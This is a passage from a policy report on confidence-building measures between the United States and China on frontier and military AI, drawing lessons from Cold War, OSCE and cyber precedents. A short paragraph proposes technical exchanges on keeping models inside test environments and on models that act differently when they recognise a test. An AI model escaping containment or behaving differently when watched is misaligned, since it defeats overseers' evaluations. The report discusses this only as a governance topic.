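| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

China endorsed the general text in The Hague but declined the more detailed one in Seoul, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden. Beijing probably preferred a bilateral statement, in which it was an equal and could control the wording and take some of the credit. By 2026 the United States had also left the summits' consensus. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared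 restricting themselves while rivals moved ahead.

Bilateral talks between the United States and China suit frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models. Two delegations can also keep a disclosure private, and they need only each other's consent to change a form. Bilateral talks suit military AI less well. Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Iran and Turkey have all used or sold drones with some autonomy, and a collision between two of those countries' drones would not involve either government.

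Large forums are useful for agreeing on terms. Puscas points to a 2013 OSCE cyber measure in which members undertook to exchange national lists of terms, with the longer-term aim of a common glossary. States could do the same for "autonomous", "incident" and "human control". Smaller countries also add pressure that the great powers do not create themselves, as neutral European states did before Helsinki in 1975. However, the General Assembly's text contains no requests to any country's armed forces, and the summits have lost the two countries whose conduct matters most.

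In July 2026 China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls. If the United States and China each take their bilateral wording to a separate group of friendly countries, the two versions will diverge. The two governments could lower that risk by publishing one agreed text in English and Chinese and sending that text to the UN.

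### A political promise or a treaty

Many governments would like a treaty on autonomous weapons and suspect that confidence-building measures will become an excuse for not writing one. Puscas found that states' views on these measures follow their views on the treaty. In UN talks on these weapons, non-aligned states insisted that the measures must not replace binding law, and Pakistan argued that they make sense only alongside it. Russia and Turkey valued the measures in their own right. Britain said a binding instrument could not take the place of risk reduction, and that states would need the measures to put any future treaty into practice.

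A treaty binds later governments and can support national laws that oblige companies to report, but it is slow. An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and the Open Skies Treaty took ten years to enter into force. If a new treaty took that long, any list of dangerous model abilities in it would be obsolete long before it took effect.

Legal force has not made such arrangements last longer, either. The United States gave six months' notice and left the Open Skies Treaty, while the Vienna Document, only a political commitment, still operates among most of its members. Legal form does affect how states leave. A state that quits a treaty has to announce it, which warns the other parties, whereas Russia simply stopped sending its Vienna Document data. Negotiators who choose a political text should therefore add a clause requiring, say, 90 days' written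 notice before either side stops.

An executive agreement falls between the two. It binds the United States under international law, but the president can conclude it without the Senate. The naval agreement of 1972 and the missile launch agreement of 1988 both took this form, and both are short and technical. An executive agreement would suit an AI incident channel or a notice of drone exercises, but it is probably more than an exchange of testing practice needs. MacCarthy and Schonander want only a regular exchange between specialists, without a treaty or even agreed norms. Lonergan points out that the arrangements of September 2026 include no enforcement or checks, and for that reason judges them as confidence-building measures. Her description fits the current arrangements, although either government could still demand checks later.

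### Which officials should lead

Bessent had good reasons to handle the AI talks himself. He already met He Lifeng regularly, he could reach the president, and he had spent the spring helping large American banks patch the flaws that Mythos had exposed. But the Treasury also imposes financial sanctions, so a Chinese delegate who describes a laboratory's failures to it is informing the people who may later decide whether to punish that laboratory. Finance officials and trade negotiators also have no authority over military drones.

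Armed forces know the most about dangerous encounters, and American and Soviet admirals made the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement work. American law is an obstacle to a similar arrangement with China. Since 1999 it has barred the Pentagon from exchanges that would expose sensitive knowledge to the Chinese military in a dozen fields, including nuclear operations, surveillance and the release of restricted information. Lawyers would have to clear every briefing. Military contacts also tend to be the first ties China cuts when it is angry.

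AI institutes have the staff to compare tests. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules, and CAISI has published unflattering evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025 China set up a loose network of universities and state-backed laboratories as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but the network cannot make commitments for the government.

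No single office has both the authority and the technical knowledge, so each delegation needs people from more than one. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to pair senior officials with technical experts. They repeat a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven men at the top of the Communist Party, who would bring authority but no engineering expertise. An easy remedy for the Geneva mismatch is to exchange lists of delegates by job title a month ahead, and to postpone the technical session if either list includes no testers. Foreign ministries could then handle the text and the calendar, while the armed forces discuss drones separately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that Chinese experts need a visible signal from the top before they can speak, which a summit can provide.

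### Where the companies sit

Xiao calls the central difficulty an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialised research groups hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, but governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, directly asked the Security Council for shared rules. Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's promises, and then create a global alert system.

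Developers have their own interests in such a scheme. Roytburg notes that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing rules that Amodei and Altman support. Both men's companies sell closed models. Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, told the same meeting that the greater danger was concentration of power in a few companies and countries. If the American delegation took technical advice only from Amodei and Altman, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a plan to restrict the open models their industry depends on.

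The chemical industry offers a useful precedent for involving companies in negotiations. Governments and chemical companies met in Canberra in 1989, while diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the companies helped work out inspection rules they could accept. American chemical firms later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The drug companies whose plants Russian inspectors visited in 1994 had far less say in the terms, and their industry fought the proposed checks on biological weapons.

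An AI company could take part without a vote by sending engineers to advise in sessions on testing and having them leave before the governments discuss sanctions or military systems. Governments would still have to speak for the companies that stay away. The American government can do so by passing laws that require reports, writing disclosure terms into government contracts, or agreeing with each developer before a round of talks on a written list of facts that officials may share. The list is the quickest option and protects the company from improvised remarks by diplomats, but a company can refuse to include worrying facts.

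The US government can also act quickly without a company's consent. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two new models, and Anthropic withdrew them from public use. The government later lifted the order for one of them. The Chinese government has at least as much power over its developers. So if either government says it cannot make a company answer a question, its rival will find that hard to believe. But a government can have this power and still not know what a company's engineers have found.

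### When other quarrels get in the way

Diplomats call it linkage when a government makes progress on one subject depend on another. A clear example is China's response to the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders and on defence policy, and suspended the maritime talks and its work with the United States on climate, drugs and crime. The military talks resumed in stages only after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. In July 2024 China halted arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

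The United States has also broken off contacts. It froze military contacts after the collision near Hainan in 2001, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon in 2023. By a rough count, one government or the other broke off military or arms control talks in 1999, 2001, 2008, 2010, 2022 and 2024, or about once every four years. If such breaks occur at random at that rate, there is a nearly 40% chance of one occurring before a programme that needs two years becomes useful, compared with about 12% for a programme that needs six months.

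Some Americans may be tempted to use linkage themselves by offering chips in return for openness about Chinese models, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such bargain and want export controls kept out of the talks altogether. Disclosures made to get chips would also be weak evidence of China's intentions, because a hostile Chinese government would want the chips as much as a peaceful one. China would stop making the disclosures when the United States stopped supplying chips.

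A confidence-building measure can survive the suspension of a more demanding treaty. When President Putin suspended New START in February 2023, Russia stopped the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but kept announcing missile launches under a separate, much less demanding agreement from 1988. Negotiators on AI could copy several features of the 1988 agreement.

- They could put each measure in its own document, with no reference to trade, so that a quarrel over tariffs gives nobody a clause to suspend.
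- They could rely on duty officers and written forms more than on ministers' meetings. A cancelled meeting makes a headline, which is often the reason for cancelling it.
- They could agree in writing that a boycott of meetings never stops urgent warnings, and that a missed meeting turns into an exchange of papers.
- They could hold expert sessions in a third country. Xiao recommends this for scientists who fear that taking part will cost them a visa later.

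Xiao also asks governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a round of talks. That is unlikely, as the chip rule of November 2026 shows, because the Commerce Department sets its own timetable. A more modest step is to warn the other side's negotiators of a new restriction a day or two ahead, so that they do not learn of it from the news as talks begin.

These devices don't work against a government that wants to do harm by withdrawing, but they lower the temptation for one that only wants to show anger. It is mildly encouraging that the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the chip rule, but Trump had told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. A measure that rests on their friendship may not outlast either man's time in office.

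### What to do first

Advisers agree that the first step should be modest but disagree about what it should cover. Xiao would start with emergency contact points in each government and with measures against misuse by terrorists and criminals, such as a shared list of critical infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks must not touch. MacCarthy and Schonander would rather start with testing methods for a short list of risks. Lonergan sees AI involvement in nuclear weapons decisions as the two countries' strongest shared worry. A May 2026 CNAS paper calls military AI the most tractable issue because both sides want to avoid unintended escalation.

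China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event on 6 October, Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add detail over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought the two sides lacked the data for arms control and should start with standards and guidelines.

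*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by American and Chinese members of a long-running unofficial dialogue, discusses how to decide which risks to address first. Sisson describes three methods. Governments can multiply the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable ways each kind of system could cause one, or begin with the systems closest to use. Each has a weakness: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the count will miss scenarios, and predictions about readiness go out of date. Sun Chenghao, replying in the same paper, would begin with mature systems while watching for immature ones that suddenly become usable. He also wants agreed "red lines" for military uses, advance notice of deployments and, eventually, legal instruments. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, looks for steps that neither side would regret, such as promises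 not to use AI to fake official messages between the two governments or to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

There is good precedent for starting with the easiest subject. In Europe, the loose promises made at Helsinki in 1975 grew into the Stockholm and Vienna rules as the officials who ran the early measures learned how little they gave away. But the Stockholm rules came eleven years after Helsinki, and that pace may be too slow for AI, since leading developers now release new models several times a year. Easy steps are also ones that a hostile state would take. Cooperation against terrorists, for example, requires neither government to reveal much about itself, so it can train the two bureaucracies to work together without easing either one's fear of the other. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, argued for starting with easy subjects when he discussed farm trade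 in Shenzhen. He is probably right that early results build trust, but success on soybeans would not advance talks on the subjects that the governments fear.

States can start with the most dangerous risks, as the superpowers did. Their 1963 hotline and their 1971 promise about unexplained nuclear detonations dealt with the worst emergencies, and neither exposed a weapon. A measure's difficulty depends mainly on how much a government must disclose, and a very dangerous subject may require very little disclosure. Kahl's promise about nuclear command requires none, and contact points for runaway models require only two lists of names. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted governments to go further and discuss the pace of frontier development in the September talks. It argued that the people who could work out a slowdown may not try until Washington or Beijing makes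 it a priority (Center for American Progress). That subject is also dangerous, but it is a poor place to start because each side would have to disclose a great deal for the other to know how fast it was moving.

A government can also act alone. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China gave its own version more than two years later. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. More than thirty countries made the same promise, but China and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution endorsing it. A government acting alone needs nobody's permission, and no rival can suspend the measure. But the rival gets information without giving any in return, and a later president can easily drop the policy, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting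 rule for large training runs. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) urged both countries to move from separate statements to shared measures, which is sound advice where the rival's response matters.

The three approaches can run together if the negotiator uses each for the steps it suits. In the first six months, before a break in relations becomes likely, the two governments could staff the contact points, test the line every week and exchange the promise about nuclear command. Meanwhile, each could publish its own rules for testing military AI, since good rules prevent accidents at home even if the other side never responds. Joint tests of a model that anyone can download could follow, then notices of drone exercises. Visits to laboratories could come last, because they go worst when hosts and guests have never dealt with each other.

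A government that adopts measures first should decide in advance how long it will wait for the other side to reciprocate. If a year passes without reciprocation, for example, it could keep the rules that help its own forces and stop publishing information that was useful only to the other side. It should announce the deadline at the start, because a rival that sees publication stop without warning may conclude that the government has something new to hide.

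## Judging whether a measure is working

Parliaments and finance ministries will eventually ask what the declarations, hotlines and visits have achieved. Officials can count the forms and meetings, but they can't know how many wars would have broken out without them. Less fighting among governments that sign more of these measures isn't proof that they work, because governments that get on well sign more and fight less whether or not the measures do anything.

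### Why success is hard to see

As an invented example, suppose two rivals face a 2% risk each year of an accidental clash, and a hotline either halves that risk or does nothing. The chance of twenty years without a clash is 82% if the hotline works and 67% if it doesn't. An official who was 50% sure at the start that the hotline works should therefore be only about 55% sure after twenty years without a clash.

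Comparing pairs of states that have signed confidence-building measures with pairs that haven't can make useless measures look effective if friendly states are more likely to sign them. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs and 100 hostile ones, and the measures have no effect. If 80 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile ones sign, and 5% of friendly pairs and 40% of hostile pairs clash whether or not they sign, then 12 of the 100 pairs with measures will clash, compared with 33 of the 100 without, so the measures will seem to have cut the risk by almost two thirds.

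The error can also make measures look harmful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. If governments mostly sign measures after a scare, measures will be more common in dangerous relationships and will seem to have made them dangerous.

Near misses are easier to study because they are much more common. American and Soviet ships had enough dangerous encounters before the 1972 naval agreement that a fall in their number could have shown up within a few years. Even so, the first quantitative test of whether the agreement had reduced them came forty years later, in Ling's Stanford dissertation, *Confidence-building measures* (2012).

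### Studies that count agreements

In *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues tried to make the comparison between states fairer by leaving out pairs that had never been rivals. They took 125 pairs of states that had seen each other as threatening rivals at some point since 1939, and recorded which security agreements each pair shared in every year from 1945 to 2006. The dataset covers 5,959 pair-years and 303 agreements: 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations.

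One research team graded each agreement from 1 to 5 by how much of a burden it places on a state, reasoning that a hostile state would avoid the more burdensome ones. A single exchange of information gets 1, regular exchanges get 3, limits on military conduct with checks get 4, and joint defence policy gets 5. The 1972 naval agreement has a 3 and NATO a 5. The grades therefore reflect how well the team expected each agreement to work, and an average over everything from a border talk to a military alliance would be little help to a government deciding whether to set up a hotline.

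The 5,959 observations provide less evidence than their number suggests because they follow the same 125 rivalries for about 48 years each. The team mostly recorded when states signed agreements, not when they stopped complying. One of its own examples is a 1992 declaration in which India and Pakistan renounced chemical weapons, yet in 1997 India disclosed that it had a stockpile.

Three members of the project used the data in an article calling such measures the missing link in the "democratic peace", the pattern that democracies hardly ever fight each other. They may be right, but democracies may also sign more agreements because they already expect not to fight.

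Ling's dissertation models notices of military activity as a trade-off between what a state could gain by exploiting them and the harm accidents would cause. In his model, governments can keep up a system of notices, and learn from it, only while they worry enough about accidents. If so, notices are least reliable shortly before an attack, when surprise is most valuable.

### The case against

Desjardins (1996), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argued that promoters had oversold the idea when it was at its most fashionable after the Cold War. In her view, rivals need as much patient negotiation to agree on these measures as on other ways of managing their relations, and the talks can fail just as easily, but success brings far less. According to Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, Desjardins also complained that specialists were relabelling too many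 ordinary initiatives as confidence-building. Counting these initiatives can make confidence-building look more successful than it is.

Sceptics can go further and argue that confidence-building measures work best between states that need them least, as the Vienna Document now does among its western members. The measures assume that states fight because they misread each other. If misreading is the only problem, the two governments have no deep quarrel and would probably have calmed down anyway. If one of them wants something it can get only by force, it will ignore the measures or abuse them.

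Confidence-building measures can also ease the pressure to limit the weapons themselves, because a president who signs a hotline agreement can tell voters that he has dealt with the danger. They can also help a government that plans to cheat. It gains a respectable record, as the Soviet Union did with its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and it can describe an invasion force as a "routine exercise".

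The Cold War offers some support for this view. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building (2024)* finds little sign that the measures persuaded members of either alliance that the other side meant well. NATO and the Soviet Union continued to argue over each other's exercises.

### The case for

Defenders of confidence-building measures mostly judge them by a lower standard. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, writes that the measures were essential to improving relations between East and West, though he concedes that they were secondary to formal arms control. He argued that after the Soviet collapse they became the main way to prevent accidental wars in troubled regions. Preventing accidents doesn't require trust, since an officer can avoid shooting at a rival by mistake without believing that the rival means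 well.

They also argue that a broken rule is a warning. If states had no duty to announce exercises, an unannounced one would not be a warning sign. In 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, the OSCE sent 56 unarmed military and civilian observers to Ukraine at its government's request. Rosa Hernández records that they were denied entry to Crimea. Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* (2014) conceded that the agreements would not resolve the crisis, but found that the Vienna Document had provided useful indicators of the Russian build-up near Ukraine.

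Officers who already know the procedures and their counterparts can draw on both in a crisis. Such contact requires few resources in quiet years, so it is worth maintaining even if it helps only once.

These claims can be roughly tested. If defenders of these measures are right, governments should break the rules more often before an attack than at other times, other governments should act on those breaches, and some communication lines should still work in the worst weeks of a crisis.

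### The Vienna Document before the invasion

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrew only some of them, and sent thousands more that November. Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* traces how other governments used the Vienna Document between then and the invasion of 24 February 2022.

| Date | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troops and called for meetings | Russia said it had no duty to answer and reportedly stayed away |
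| May 2021 | Switzerland asked to inspect parts of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions | Russia agreed |
| January 2022 | Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions | Russia refused, citing Covid-19 |
| 9 February 2022 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about a joint exercise with Russia | Belarus came to a meeting and said the exercise was too small to report |
| 11 February 2022 | Ukraine asked Russia about its forces near the border and in Crimea | Russia sent a late letter and stayed away from both meetings |

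The 2021 requests produced little of use. Ukrinform's *Escalation in eastern Ukraine* reports that the April meetings ended with recommendations to Moscow. In February 2022, Ukraine's envoy said Russia had followed none of them, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. The Swiss inspectors' report went only to OSCE members and remains secret.

In February 2022 Russia had 48 hours to answer Ukraine's request under the Vienna Document about Russian military activity. Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, reported that Kyiv refused to count Russia's letter as a reply because it came after the deadline and lacked substance. The Russian foreign ministry said that Russia was doing nothing it had to report, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. The Russian delegation in Vienna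 described the activity as "routine and scheduled" exercises, according to TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*.

Forty-four of the OSCE's 57 members attended the consultations on 15 February 2022, but Russia did not. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), the minutes of a further meeting three days later, includes Ukraine's estimate of 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops and more than 1,800 tanks. That is far above the level at which a single exercise needs advance notice, and Canada's delegate said that Russia had given none. Giving no notice was consistent with "scheduled" exercises only if Russia treated the force as many small ones, as it had with Zapad.

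Everyone at that meeting had information about the troops. Ukraine and Canada gave similar totals, and Canada cited commercially available satellite pictures. Governments disagreed about whether President Putin would use the troops. On 8 February he had assured the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that Russia would not make the crisis worse. On 18 February the German delegate, speaking also for France, noted Russia's announcement that some units were going home and said the two countries were still waiting for proof. American officials had warned of an invasion for weeks, based on their own intelligence.

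The argument that a broken rule gives warning therefore needs some qualification. Russia had also refused to explain itself in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. An observer who remembered this would have learned little from a second refusal in February. Russia's refusal of inspections was new, since it had let the Swiss in eight months earlier. Suppose an observer in January 2022 thought an invasion 20% likely, and that Russia would have refused inspectors 90% of the time if it planned to invade and 30% of the time if it only wanted to frighten Ukraine. The refusal should have raised the estimate to about 43%. The estimate would have risen further if a wave of Covid-19 infections had not made Russia's excuse plausible.

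The record also supports the charge that states can use these measures to deceive. Lithuania's delegate complained that Russia had used its official notices to build a pretext by accusing Ukraine of planning to retake the Donbas by force. Canada's delegate pointed out that Russia routinely inspected other members while obstructing inspections on its own territory.

Belarus was more polite. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) said its attendance at the meeting showed respect for the Vienna Document but did not mean it accepted that the procedure applied. Lithuania welcomed its willingness to talk in a statement circulated by the OSCE, while the European Union's representative regretted that Belarus had given no proper account of the numbers involved. On the day of the meeting, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to observe each other's exercises. Ten days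 later, Russian forces attacked Ukraine from Belarus. Ukraine had few troops north of Kyiv, though nobody has shown that Belarusian assurances were the reason.

Davis concludes that the document drew attention to the build-up but could not reverse it, and that such agreements can at best give early warning. In this case, most of the governments already had that warning. The meetings probably made it easier for 44 of them to say together that Russia would not explain itself, but the sanctions and weapons that followed had many other causes.

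Routine contact did somewhat better. On 1 March 2022 American and Russian officers opened a telephone line to avoid accidental clashes over Ukraine. By that November they had used it only once beyond its regular tests, but the Russians had kept answering. Notices of missile launches also continued. Both arrangements protected Russia from a war with the United States that it did not want. Davis was somewhat surprised that Russia and Ukraine both reported their 2021 arms imports and exports during 2022.

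### What became of the document

According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Russia temporarily suspended the Vienna Document in January 2022 and withdrew from it permanently that March. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that when Russia confirmed in March 2023 that it would send no data, its delegation insisted it was not renouncing its obligations.

Compliance has also slipped on the other side. In June 2025 Kravchenko, the Russian delegate, listed twelve governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Germany, that had been late that year in sending him their evaluation quotas, and five that had failed to send Russia invitations. Russia had by then stopped sending its own forms. He also complained that leaked information had guided strikes on Russia, but he named no site or strike, so his listeners could not check the claim. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which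 have fought each other, now carry out only part of the document.

Graef (2025) wants the OSCE to rethink its rules on announcing and observing exercises, now that armies rely on drones and long-range precision weapons, and to help monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. The Russian government may not agree. *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (Sputnik, 6 December 2026) reports that Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation in Vienna, doubted that the organisation should have any part in a future arms control system.

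### Sixteen measures on cyber security

Software is harder to count than tanks, and the OSCE's cyber measures are the closest precedent for AI. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* lists eleven measures on openness from 2013 and five on cooperation from 2016. All 57 members made a political commitment to these measures, but the measures are not binding.

Governments have adopted one measure more than any other: naming a contact person for cyber incidents. The OSCE reports that 98% of its members, all but one, have done so. Szilvia Tóth, an OSCE cyber security officer, says members use the network to share information and help each other, and calls it more than a "virtual phonebook". The OSCE's history of its first ten years records a test of the network in November 2016, followed later by a first meeting of the contacts in Vienna, an online course and a report on cooperation with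 companies.

Those activities are real, but mostly the kind that friendly officials enjoy. Other measures call for governments to set up protected channels and consult when a cyber incident threatens to cause political or military tension. No government is publicly known to have used these measures with a rival during an attack.

States have had occasions to use the OSCE network. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide and crippled the shipping firm Maersk. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia eight months later. On the morning of Russia's 2022 invasion, hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine used, and the operators of thousands of German wind turbines lost remote control of them. Western governments publicly blamed Russia that May. All these governments belong to the OSCE, and if they exchanged private messages through the OSCE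 network, they have not said so. The Obama administration's warning to Moscow in October 2016 went through the nuclear centres, a month before the OSCE network's first test.

The cyber measures also lack anything that a government could visibly break. Everyone could see that Russia missed a 48-hour deadline in February 2022, but a voluntary consultation has no deadline to miss. Radicevic, in the OSCE Yearbook for 2017, treats confidence-building measures as a way to make governments practise norms, such as not knowingly letting others launch cyberattacks from their territory, but a government accused of breaking that norm can always say it did not know.

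*Cyber Confidence Building Measures*, from the Berlin think tank interface, reports that few researchers have studied how states carry out such measures and hardly any have compared regions. A government that sets up a similar contact network for AI could publish how quickly contacts answer test messages, including those from rivals, which would be a better indicator than the number of contacts listed.

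### A working checklist

Officials could judge any measure in this report by asking seven questions once a year. Someone other than the negotiators should answer them, because negotiators rarely report that their own agreement is not working.

- Do both sides use it? Count the messages, forms and visits, and also count who reads them. A channel for emergencies may have a quiet year for good reasons, so it needs regular tests to show that it still works.
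- Is it on time? Record the slowest replies as well as the average. One answer that takes three days can do more harm than a hundred prompt ones do good.
- Does it work in bad weeks? A line that answers 48 of 52 weekly tests has a 92% success rate. But if three of the four failures came in the month after new sanctions, it worked only one week in four when relations were worst.
- Do declarations match independent intelligence? Analysts should pick declared facts at random and check them, including some that satellites can't see. Otherwise a government could tell the truth about its buildings and lie about what goes on in them.
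- Do questions get answers? Sort replies into those that never came, those that came without content, and those with a fact the other side could check. Russia's letter and Belarus's polite attendance in February 2022 both belong in the middle group.
- Has either side changed its plans because of it? It might have cancelled an alert, put off a public accusation or lowered its estimate of the rival's forces.
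- What has it leaked? The security services should look for details that only the measure revealed, in target lists, sanctions files, hostile speeches and rival products. A complaint about a leak should name at least one case.

The question about plans is the hardest to answer accurately, because officials may credit a message with a decision they would have taken anyway. A government can get better evidence by asking its analysts to record how likely they think it is that an event is hostile, before and after reading the other side's message about it. If twenty messages lower the average estimate from 30% to 29%, the measure is providing almost no reassurance. If they lower it to 10%, the measure is reassuring the analysts, and about two of the twenty events should later turn out to have been hostile. If six do, the other side may have been using the measure to deceive.

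The answers shouldn't be combined into a single score. A measure that both sides use promptly every week is still bad if it reveals a list of targets, and missile launch notices are worth keeping even though they rarely change anyone's plans.

### The US-China channel in December 2026

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September can't yet be judged by these criteria. Neither government has announced a test or a message, so outsiders have no exchange to time or check against intelligence, and probably nothing has been sent that could leak. Ten weeks is too soon to call the channel a failure. The American and Soviet governments took about ten months after the Cuban crisis to open their hotline.

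The only evidence so far comes from periods of tension, and it concerns the politics around the channel. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite new American chip rules, but China's record of unanswered calls after 1999 is a reason to expect little from the channel during a dispute until it has carried routine messages through one.

The two governments could begin testing the channel weekly before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. They could publish only how many test messages were sent and answered, which would reveal no secrets. If the truce lapsed, the replies over the next few weeks would be the first useful evidence of whether the channel works.
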